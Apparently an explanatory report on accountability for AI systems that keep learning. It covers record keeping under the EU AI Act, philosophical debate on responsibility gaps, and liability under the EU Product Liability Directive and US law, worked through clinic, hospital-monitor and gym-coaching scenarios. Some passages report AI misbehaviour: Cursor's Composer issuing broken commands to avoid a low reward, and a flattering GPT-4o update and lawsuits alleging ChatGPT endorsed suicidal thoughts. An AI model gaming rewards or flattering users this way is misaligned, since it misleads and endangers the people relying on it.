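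Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. According to *Record keeping*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, a deployer that identifies one must tell the provider first and then the authorities, and takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A developer that needs an urgent rollback should therefore preserve the faulty version first.

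Under the Act, each party keeps the logs it controls, and no one has to hold the full set. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that companies pass information through their direct contracts. The clinic would need such a contract anyway, though a court may also order disclosure once there is a claim.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The records that make a replay possible can also expose the people in them. An input may contain a patient's details, and a stored conversation may include things a user told nobody else. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping records applies unless data protection law requires something different. Six months may be too short to investigate a missing permission check that went unnoticed for a year, but each extra month of storage leaves more private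 data that someone could steal or misuse.

Some developers store only a hash, a short code calculated from a text. They can use the hash later to check that a text is unaltered, but nobody can recover the text from it. Nautiyal's training logs contained hashes, so the study had to generate new answers instead of examining the ones the model had learned from.

Retention periods should depend on the type of record. Version numbers, system instructions, test results and approvals usually contain little personal data, so a developer can keep them for years. Checkpoints are also worth keeping, but with restricted access, because models can memorise parts of their training data. Inputs and memory contents are more sensitive, but nobody can replay a case without them. The operator could encrypt them, delete them after a period based on how long harms usually take to surface, and suspend deletion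 of the affected records when someone reports an incident.

Raw feedback is the best record to delete early. Without it, a developer can't retrain with the suspect examples removed, but can still compare checkpoints to find out whether the update caused the harm. The developer should at least record where each batch of feedback came from and how it turned that feedback into rewards, since those choices, rather than any one user's conversation, may have caused the harm.

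## Judging who is to blame for learned behaviour

Tracing a leak to an update shows which change caused it, but not whether anyone deserves blame. The developer of the clinic's coding assistant never told it to leave out the permission check, and the clinic didn't know the assistant's behaviour had changed. Philosophers have argued for more than 20 years about whether it would be fair to blame anyone in such a case.

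### Matthias's argument

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, compared learning machines with ordinary ones. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave. If the machine behaves that way, the operator is responsible for what they do with it, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning in use has no fixed description of this kind. The argument has four steps:

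1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently.
2. If a machine learns while it is in use, its manufacturer and operator cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. They cannot control what it does either, because its behaviour depends more and more on its surroundings and experience.
4. So when learned behaviour does harm, it would be unjust to blame either of them.

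Matthias gives the example of elevators that learn the traffic patterns in an office tower and adjust themselves to shorten waiting times. One day an executive waits half an hour for an elevator and misses an important meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this delay. The elevators learn by trial and error, so making some errors is part of how they work.

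Matthias does not propose banning machines that learn. Tasks such as medical diagnosis and traffic control seem too complex for fixed programs, so society will keep using these machines and have to deal with the responsibility gap.

### Sparrow's extension to weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not to blame if they took proper care and warned the military that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who makes choices that a commander cannot fully control but is too young to bear the blame for them. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths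 it causes, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

This argument applies only to machines that choose their own targets in a stronger sense than behaving unpredictably. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible for the decision to fire. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that no military robot then in existence chose its targets in the stronger sense. A coding assistant that has learned to leave out a check seems closer to the artillery, so the case for a responsibility gap in its case depends on Matthias's premises.

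### What people can foresee

The first premise is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how precise the knowledge has to be. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will step into the road, or whether any child will. We still blame the driver if a child is hit, because that kind of harm was easy to foresee.

Matthias accepts that manufacturers can make statistical predictions, but considers them irrelevant to responsibility because they cannot rule out errors. Yet people are often to blame for taking a risk, and a risk is a probability of harm. A developer can know roughly how many answers a day will omit a necessary check without knowing which ones.

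In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to change the way it walks, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer may never have thought of galloping, but it could have foreseen that a robot free to change its gait might move faster, and could have limited its speed.

The second premise also fits some learning loops better than others. Most language models still have separate periods of training and use, so a developer can test each new checkpoint before anyone relies on it. Matthias expected useful machines to lose this separation. He also distinguished neural networks from older programs that stored their knowledge as written rules, which people could inspect and correct. Agents with persistent memory partly return to this older approach.

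### Control over the loop

People can control a learning loop without controlling each action it produces. They choose the reward, limit what the system may change and decide whether to leave the loop running. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but this kind of responsibility is the main issue for most learning loops.

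Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The manager can't use that unpredictability as an excuse, because they knew about it when they released the vehicle. The 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly attributes any accountability gap in the military to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions.

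*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) turns this idea into a rule that when nobody seems responsible for a harm, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily made the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit personally. Gong argues that, in theory, every supposed gap involves at least one such person. In the clinic's case, it might be the executive who decided to retrain the assistant on programmers' reactions. The rule identifies someone who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong, because an executive could meet both conditions after taking every reasonable precaution.

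*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage, arguing that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. The claim about AI may be right, but it doesn't follow that some person must be responsible, since a landslide cannot bear responsibility either and sometimes nobody is to blame for one.

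### The cases that remain

These replies do not cover cases where everyone took proper care and nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm. Such cases should become rarer as developers publish their failures. An engineer might once have been excused for not expecting a model to issue broken commands to avoid a low reward, but that excuse is much weaker now that Cursor's Composer has been seen doing it.

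Harm can also result from many small actions, none of them blameworthy. Thousands of programmers rejected suggestions containing the permission check, usually for sensible reasons. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether a group can itself be responsible.

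In other cases, someone is at fault, but only slightly. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can bear according to leading theories and how much we intuitively think someone should bear. If an engineer forgets one test and 10,000 patients' files leak as a result, the blame the engineer deserves for this ordinary mistake may seem far too small for the harm.

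An investigator should also distinguish cases where nobody is to blame from cases where someone is, but missing records make it impossible to tell who. If the developer deleted the old checkpoints without good reason, it may deserve blame for the deletion itself.

### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, each of which could arise at the clinic.

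| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The programmer cannot tell a patient why the code had no check |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The clinic is publicly run, and its supplier won't disclose how it trained the assistant |
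| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think only about how many suggestions programmers accept |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A tool that explains the assistant's suggestions might help the programmer answer the patient, but it wouldn't make the engineers care about privacy. Compensation would help the patients but wouldn't explain why the leak happened.

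Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a remedy called "meaningful human control", which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people, software and organisations to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The clinic's arrangement fails this condition if it responds to programmers' wish for tidy code but not to patients' interest in privacy. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise their responsibility for its behaviour, and be able to act on it.

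An assistant with a learning loop can stop meeting the tracing condition as it changes, because a programmer who understood the old version may not understand the new one. The developer and operator therefore need to check the condition again after significant updates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control if nobody can show that the systems still respond to the right reasons.

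Their proposal is more useful for designing a system than for judging a past harm. If nobody met the tracing condition, the investigator still has to decide who should have made sure somebody did.

### Accepting responsibility before or after a harm

Champagne and Tonkens propose filling the gap by agreement. A person of high military or political rank would sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects that person to its actions. In exchange, the person would have the prestige of the office. Choosing someone to blame without their consent would be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens argue that informed consent makes the arrangement fair. They do not endorse using the weapons.

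A company could adapt this by naming an executive who accepts responsibility for every version its loop releases. Patients would know who had to answer to them, and the executive would have a strong reason to ask about the tests. But an executive who was careful does not become careless by having signed an agreement. The arrangement could also protect others from blame if the company paid someone to take it but gave them no power to stop a release. The executive's consent means little unless they know what the loop may change and have the authority to switch it off.

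Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people, not too few. The argument starts with a lorry driver who hits and kills a child but is not to blame. It would still be callous for the driver to walk away and call it bad luck. The parents are entitled to an explanation and to hear that the driver took care. Kiener calls this obligation strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm that they had a duty to guard against. It differs from strict liability in law, which can require payment without fault.

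Many people who develop, test, approve or use an AI system would meet both conditions. Nobody can question them all, but choosing only a few would be arbitrary. Kiener earlier proposed that people in suitable positions could make themselves responsible after a harm by declaring that they were. In the newer article, the declaration has a smaller role. The person was already answerable, and volunteering makes it fair for others to question them.

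Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks. Applied broadly, this duty could make every programmer who rejected a permission check answerable to the clinic's patients. That seems excessive, especially if the programmers didn't know that their rejections would train the assistant. The duty is more convincing for people with a specific role, such as testing the update.

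Some critics will object that answerability does not fill a gap in blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it isn't clear why we would also need blame, except where their answers reveal a fault. One reason to keep blame, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that people who can regularly avoid it when they do wrong have less incentive to be careful. The two positions are compatible if the investigator asks for explanations first and assigns blame only if those explanations reveal carelessness.

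### Accepting that nobody is to blame

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that AI will sometimes do harm for which nobody is to blame. Society already tolerates the occasional collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would tolerate such harm from AI too, if the AI reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if its failures are as rare as technology allows.

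Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but think this answer assumes too much. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but standards for AI are still disputed. If technical experts set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they did enough when the public would reasonably disagree. Courts have faced a similar problem with doctors and become less willing to rely only on the profession's opinion when judging negligence.

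The philosopher Königs argues that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne replies, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, that nobody can call something a responsibility gap and remain indifferent to it, because the term implies that something is wrong. This is a good objection to indifference, but people can care about a gap and still accept it. For example, a hospital can regret that nobody is to blame for an injury, explain what happened and help the patient, and still judge that the system was worth using.

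### Blaming the nearest person

When people look for someone to blame, the person who last touched the system is usually the easiest to find. Elish, cited by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

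In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. An operator on board could have intervened, and the legal process concentrated on her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber also bears some blame for testing features on public roads before they were safe, as do the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. The operator may still have been at fault, but that doesn't excuse Uber or the authorities.

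Requiring a person to approve each decision does not always settle who is to blame. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on a computer to identify the targets. If the computer presents a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot has little real control despite making the final decision.

### The engineer, the manager and the clinician

Suppose the monitors on a hospital ward sound an alarm when a patient seems to be getting worse, and learn from how staff respond. The developer's engineer sets a reward of 1 for an alarm that staff act on, −1 for one they dismiss and 0 for silence. Patients with chronic lung disease often have low oxygen readings even when they are stable, so staff act on only 30% of their alarms. Sounding an alarm for one of these patients therefore earns an average of

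0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

The monitors learn to stay silent. A manager at the developer approves the update. One night a doctor takes a monitor's silence to mean that a patient with lung disease is stable, and reaches the patient too late to prevent serious harm.

The engineer could not have predicted which patient would suffer, but could have done this calculation before training began and foreseen this kind of harm, because the reward gave the monitors no penalty for missing an emergency. The engineer would have a better excuse if the reward had heavily penalised missed emergencies but the hospital had wrongly recorded many emergencies as planned transfers. The staff who dismissed the alarms also helped to train the monitors, but they were responding to the patients in front of them and may not have known that their dismissals had this effect.

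Whether the manager is to blame depends partly on the test results. Suppose the developer tested both versions on 4,000 recorded emergencies.

| Patients | Emergencies | Detected by old version | Detected by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chronic lung disease | 200 | 180 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| All others | 3,800 | 3,420 (90%) | 3,460 (91%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) | 3,580 (89.5%) |

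The total hardly changed, but the new version missed four in ten emergencies among patients with lung disease. If the manager saw the separate figures and approved the update anyway, the case for blaming the manager is strong. If the manager saw only the total, the investigator has to ask whether a competent manager would have requested more detail. The case would be stronger if the manager had ignored testers' doubts, as OpenAI did when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update. If the manager had overruled a warning from the engineer, the manager would bear more of the blame, having had the power to stop the release.

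The doctor's mistake is the easiest to see, but it may be the most excusable. After two years of good experience with the old version, the doctor had reason to trust the monitors, but the update made that experience misleading. A notice about "fewer unnecessary alarms" would not have changed this. The doctor would be at fault if the hospital had clearly warned staff about patients with lung disease and told them to check these patients every hour, and the doctor had time to do so but didn't.

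Blaming one party does not automatically reduce the blame on the others. Kiener, following the philosopher Zimmerman, rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. The manager's failure to read the results doesn't mean the engineer designed the reward any more carefully. Compensation is different, because the parties do have to divide a fixed sum.

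If all three took proper care and the harm was of a kind nobody could have expected, none of them is to blame. They still owe the patient an honest account of what they did, and an executive who accepted responsibility for the loop in advance should make sure the patient gets it.

### Questions for an investigator

Questions for the engineer:

- What behaviour would have earned the highest reward, and did you work this out before training?
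- Which harms did the reward ignore, and had similar systems already caused them?
- What did you tell the manager about these limits?
- Could you have changed the reward or stopped the loop, and did anyone overrule you?

Questions for the manager:

- What did the tests show about the patients most at risk, and did you ask for their results separately?
- Who had doubts about the update, and what did you do about them?
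- Could you have delayed the release, limited it to a few wards or kept the old version?
- What did you tell the hospital about the change, and how did you expect to learn of any harm?

Questions for the clinician:

- Did you know that the system had changed, and what exactly did the notice tell you?
- What did your training and experience lead you to expect from it?
- With the time and information you had, could you have noticed that it was wrong?
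- Were you free to disregard the system, and did you skip any check that the hospital required regardless of what it showed?

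## Working out who must pay compensation

A court has to decide who pays an injured person's bills even if the people involved in the accident never agree on who was to blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, explicitly addresses products that keep learning. It imposes liability without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. In the US, courts are still working out whether an AI system is a product.

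### The injured gym member

Suppose a European developer supplies an exercise-coaching system to a chain of gyms in March 2027. The system chooses each member's exercises and weights. Members rate each session, and the system retrains on their ratings every night.

Members who enjoy hard sessions give them five stars, while those who strain a muscle often stop coming and give no rating. Over eight months the system gradually sets harder routines. One member, aged 55, has told it about an old back injury. The original version would have had her squat with 40 kg. In November the system sets 65 kg, and she damages a disc in her spine.

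Her right to compensation depends on the type of loss, under Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment | €4,000 | Yes |
| Lost wages | €8,700 | Yes, because they result from the injury |
| Pain and suffering | €12,000 | Only as far as national law allows |
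| A watch that broke when she fell | €300 | Yes, even if she sometimes used it for work |
| A tablet that she used only for work | €1,500 | No |

If national law covers the pain and suffering in full, she can claim €25,000.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a member who wasted €600 on useless coaching but wasn't hurt would have no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable for injuries the agents cause but not for purely financial losses.

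These limits exclude much of the harm that learning loops can do. Privacy breaches and discrimination alone don't give anyone a claim under the directive, so it would not help most of the clinic's patients, or help job applicants whom recruitment software wrongly rejected. They would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

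### Whether the system is defective

The directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Recitals accompany the articles and guide courts in interpreting them, but are not themselves rules.

Information does not count as a product, so if the member had taken the 65 kg figure from an e-book, she would have no claim against its publisher under the directive. The developer might argue that a training routine is information too. This argument seems weak because the software calculated the weight for this particular member, but it will be harder to separate information from a product when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in conversation.

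A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What any one person believed about its safety does not change the test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and, under Article 7(2)(c), the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

Under Recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour does harm, although an ability to learn isn't a defect in itself. Matthias argued that such unpredictability makes it unjust to blame the manufacturer. Even if that is right, the manufacturer can still have to pay, because liability under the directive doesn't depend on blame.

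The member has a strong case because the system had information about her back injury and set a weight more than 60% above what the original version would have set. According to Recital 31, a general warning to consult a doctor would not make a dangerous system safe in law. Restoring the original version after the accident doesn't by itself prove that the later one was defective, so developers need not avoid a rollback for fear of admitting a fault.

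### Why "it learned that later" may not be a defence

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was released. This defence would help the developer, because the system was safe in March and had become dangerous by November.

Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. The rule also covers updates, substantial modifications and a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Recital 50 explicitly includes defects that arise through machine-learning algorithms.

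Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or can supply software updates. The developer designed the nightly retraining and could have sent the gyms a corrected version on any day between March and November. It therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the system learned the dangerous routines later.

The result could differ if the developer had delivered a fixed system, could not update it, and had not agreed to any retraining. If the chain's own engineer then added a learning loop, the developer could use the defence. But if the developer had supplied the loop and then given up control, the member could argue that the defect was there from the start, because the system had no limit on how far ratings could push up the weights, and that her injury was a delayed result of that omission.

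The developer could not use the defence if it had noticed the drift in September and prepared a safety update to correct it, but not released the update. It would be in a better position if it had released the update and the chain had failed to install it, because Recital 51 excludes liability for a missing update when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

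Another defence applies when scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough.

The developer would struggle to show that the defect was undiscoverable. Researchers have known for years that systems trained on approval can learn unwanted behaviour, and a monthly comparison of the weights set for members with back injuries would have revealed this drift if the developer had made one.

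For a system that keeps changing, the date of the relevant knowledge also matters. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product was released "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. A developer might therefore argue that it need only show that nobody could have found the defect in March. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer has to keep up with new methods of finding defects. If someone published a suitable test in August, the developer probably could not rely on what was known in March.

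Countries that already exclude this defence can keep doing so, but they can add new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and only where the public interest justifies it. Finland will keep its longstanding exclusion, while Germany will allow the defence except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). People harmed by the same defect might therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

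### When the gym chain counts as a manufacturer

The chain used the system as the developer intended, so it is not a manufacturer under the directive. Neither are the members whose ratings the system learned from. The chain could still be liable under national negligence law if its trainers had ignored a series of complaints about heavy weights.

If the chain had offered the system to members under its own brand, it would count as a manufacturer alongside the developer. It would also count as one under Article 8(2) if it substantially modified the system outside the developer's control and then put it into use.

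Under the directive, whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, such as the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. A gym's coaching system is unlikely to be high-risk unless it is also a medical device. If no safety law sets a threshold, the directive's own test has two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

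For example, the original system might limit increases in weight to 5% a week. If the chain removed this limit without the developer's agreement, the change would probably meet both conditions. The chain could escape liability by proving that the injury came from a part it hadn't changed, such as a video that taught members the wrong way to squat.

It is less clear whether the developer would also be liable. Article 4(5) lists authorising changes and being able to send updates as forms of control, but doesn't put "and" or "or" between them. The recitals describe them separately, which suggests that either is enough. On that reading, the product remained within the developer's control because the developer could still send updates, even though the chain had removed the limit.

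The developer can reasonably reply that if the ability to send updates put every change within its control, hardly any customer who modified connected software would count as a manufacturer, and Article 8(2) would have little effect on such products. A court might therefore ask who controlled the particular change. This is an interpretation of the text, and the two sides will probably argue about it.

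### Getting the evidence

The member has to prove that the system was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She has her medical records and perhaps a screenshot showing 65 kg, but the developer has nearly all the other evidence.

Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. She might request the November checkpoint, the original version, the reward calculation and the test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could mean a chart of the weights set each month instead of several million log entries. The developer can request evidence too, such as records of her earlier back treatment.

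Article 10 then allows the court to presume some facts:

- If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. It must also do so if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the system is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
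- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the member has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by showing that she ignored the recommended weight and lifted 90 kg.

The directive does not set a numerical threshold for "likely". Suppose the yearly rate of back injuries among similar members rose from 2 to 5 per 1,000 as the system changed. By the excess-share calculation, 60% of the later injuries are in excess of the number expected at the old rate, which should help her.

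The member's claim is harder to prove if the developer kept few records. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the member cannot use it to obtain a checkpoint that the developer deleted in the ordinary course of business. Under Recital 46, a product without legally required logging is presumed defective, but the AI Act's logging rules probably don't cover this system. If they don't, the member would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. Poor records could hurt the developer too, because it might need the old checkpoint to show that the original version would also have set 65 kg.

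### Dividing the bill

Under Article 12 of the directive, two parties liable for the same damage are each liable for the whole amount. If the chain had sold the system under its own brand, the member could collect her €25,000 from either the chain or the developer without waiting for them to agree on their shares.

The party that paid could then try to recover part of the money from the other under national law. If a court assigned 70% to the developer and 30% to the chain, a developer that had paid in full could recover €7,500 from the chain. If the chain had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear that loss and the member would keep her compensation.

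If the developer built the system on another company's model and that model was defective, that company could also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. It would have a defence if the defect came from the coaching system's design, such as a reward based on members' ratings. A small software company can agree in advance that the manufacturer using its component will not seek repayment from it, but this does not affect an injured person's claim.

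A contract can't take away the member's rights under the directive, so a clause in her membership agreement excluding liability for the coaching system's defects would not stop this claim. The court could reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example if the system had told her to stop when she felt pain and she continued. Carelessness by a third party, such as a trainer, would not reduce what the developer owes her.

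### Liability for changes that needed no new approval

A manufacturer that follows a pre-approved change plan can avoid a new assessment but may still have to pay compensation. Suppose the developer also sells a version for patients recovering from surgery, and this version is a medical device and a high-risk system under the AI Act. The change plan allows monthly retraining if the average load rises no more than 10% above that of the original version.

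One retrained version raises the average load by only 6%, but that average combines a 3% rise for nine in ten patients with a 33% rise for the rest, who are mostly over 70. The version passes the plan's test, and one of the older patients is injured.

The AI Act does not treat a change covered by the plan as a substantial modification, and the Product Liability Directive adopts the same classification. But even if a change isn't substantial, the manufacturer can lose the defence that the defect arose after the product was placed on the market. Article 11(2) of the Directive removes that defence whenever software within the manufacturer's control, including an ordinary update, caused the defect.

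The defence for products that comply with the law probably wouldn't help the manufacturer either. It applies only when compliance caused the defect, and the plan allowed the developer to retrain the system but didn't require it to release this version. If the retrained version is defective, the manufacturer can be liable even though it followed the plan exactly. This conclusion comes from reading the two laws together, and courts haven't tested it because the directive doesn't apply yet.

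Following the plan could still help the manufacturer. A court has to consider safety requirements when it decides whether a product is defective, and the manufacturer could argue that patients were entitled to expect only the approved test. That argument is weak here, because an average gives little information about the patients most at risk. Departing from the plan could be worse for the manufacturer, because it might break a mandatory safety rule and lead the court to presume a defect.

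Manufacturers may object that this gives them a reason not to retrain, even when retraining would help most patients. But they can also be liable when they control a product and fail to supply an update it needs for safety. Testing the loads for older patients separately before each release would be a better response than not retraining.

### The ten-year limit

An injured person has three years to start a claim from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Under Article 17, the right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the product reached the market or entered use, unless the person has already started proceedings. For injuries that take a long time to appear, this limit is 25 years.

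For the gym's system, the ten years would end in March 2037. But a substantial modification makes it essentially a new product and starts a new ten-year period. Under Recital 40, such a modification can come from continuous learning as well as from an update, and the new period starts when the modification is "actually made". If the system changed substantially in June 2030, the new period would run until June 2040.

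That date is hard to identify when a system changes every night. After three years of small changes, the system may be very different even though no single update was substantial. The directive does not specify whether the new period starts on the night when the total change became substantial, or how to identify that night. The developer would at least need to keep the original version and regularly compare later versions with it.

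A change plan could also shorten the time available for claims. Planned changes are not substantial modifications, and under Recital 58 ordinary updates do not restart the ten-year period. Suppose that period ends in March 2037. The developer retrains the system under its plan in January 2037, and the new version injures someone that June. On this reading, the injured person has no claim under the directive, but would have had one if the change had been unplanned and substantial. A court may try to avoid this odd result.

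Continuous learning could also bring older systems under the new directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old directive still covers earlier ones. (The original text said "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May.) If a system supplied in June 2026 has learned enough by 2028 to count as substantially modified, Recital 40 suggests that the new directive would apply to the modified version.

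### How far EU countries have got

Each country must put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress.

The German parliament then passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. But Austria's government had only consulted on a draft and had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

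A delay matters to injured people because they generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not give someone a new claim.

The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the rule on excessive difficulty, which might make it easier for the gym member to benefit from the presumptions. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, since countries may vary its rules only where it permits them to.

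### Is an AI system a product in the US?

US product liability is mainly state law. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, but it can succeed even if what caused the harm wasn't a product. Lawyers often make both claims in case a court decides that an app or chatbot isn't a product.

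In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, California judge McLaughlin (2023) let a strict liability claim over the Uber app go ahead because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product. The judge had to accept that allegation as true at that stage, and trial court rulings of this kind do not bind other courts.

In 2025 a federal court considered a claim against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The court treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. If other courts adopt this distinction, the gym member would be in a fairly good position, because her complaint that the system had no safe limit on the weights it set concerns its design. Someone harmed by a chatbot's words would have more trouble separating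 the design from the expression.

The third ruling concerned social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. But the court would not extend product liability to those features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. The plaintiffs therefore won without establishing that a platform is a product. The gym member could also sue for negligence, but she would have to prove that the developer had been careless, which the EU directive does not require.

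### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, neither the gym system's developer nor the chain could escape liability by saying that the system had taught itself to set heavier weights.

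The law bars defendants from using "the AI did it" as a defence, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. The member would still have to prove her case, and the defendants could still dispute what caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it or point to someone else's fault. Their lawyers may therefore use much of the same evidence to argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen that ratings would have this effect, which may answer a negligence claim.

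### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The best-known US claims about a chatbot's behaviour are against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In November 2025 another family alleged that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of their 23-year-old son, Zane Shamblin (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

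In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 such cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI designed it to be sycophantic and rushed its testing. The court found that the cases raised common questions and were complex enough to handle together, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. In coordinating the cases, the court did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective or whether it caused any of the deaths.

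OpenAI disputes the first of these points. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company on 14 October, and their claims are also allegations.

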